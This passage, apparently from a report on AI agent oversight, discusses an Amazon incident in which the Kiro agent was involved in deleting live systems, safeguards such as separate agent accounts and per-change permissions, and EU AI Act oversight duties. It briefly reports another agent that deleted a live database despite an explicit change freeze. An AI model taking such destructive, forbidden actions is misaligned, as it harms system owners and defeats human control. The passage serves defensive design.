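Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how much the AI was to blame, but their accounts of the missing safeguard are compatible. An engineer's role allowed a destructive change, and nobody else had to approve it. It is unclear from either account whether the engineer had switched off Kiro's approval requests or approved the deletion, and better wording could have helped only if the engineer was shown a request.

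Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that the company didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by AI agents.

A company can make a checkpoint harder to bypass by giving the agent its own account, without permission to delete live systems. A separate service would grant that permission for one approved change and then withdraw it. The company should test this by attempting a forbidden change and confirming that it fails. Telling the agent what not to do is weaker protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes another agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes. The company behind that agent responded by automatically separating live data from development work.

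Strict permissions can slow a repair, and an outage may take down the approval service itself, so engineers need emergency access. The agent shouldn't be able to use it, and each use should alert someone else.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to intervene or stop them. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand their capacities and limitations and detect unexpected behaviour. The Act also explicitly requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

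These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. An online shop's failover tool probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

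Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because experts also follow wrong advice and practice alone doesn't stop them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The company running the failover tool controls much of that context, including how many requests its engineers receive, what evidence they can see, and how often it wakes them.
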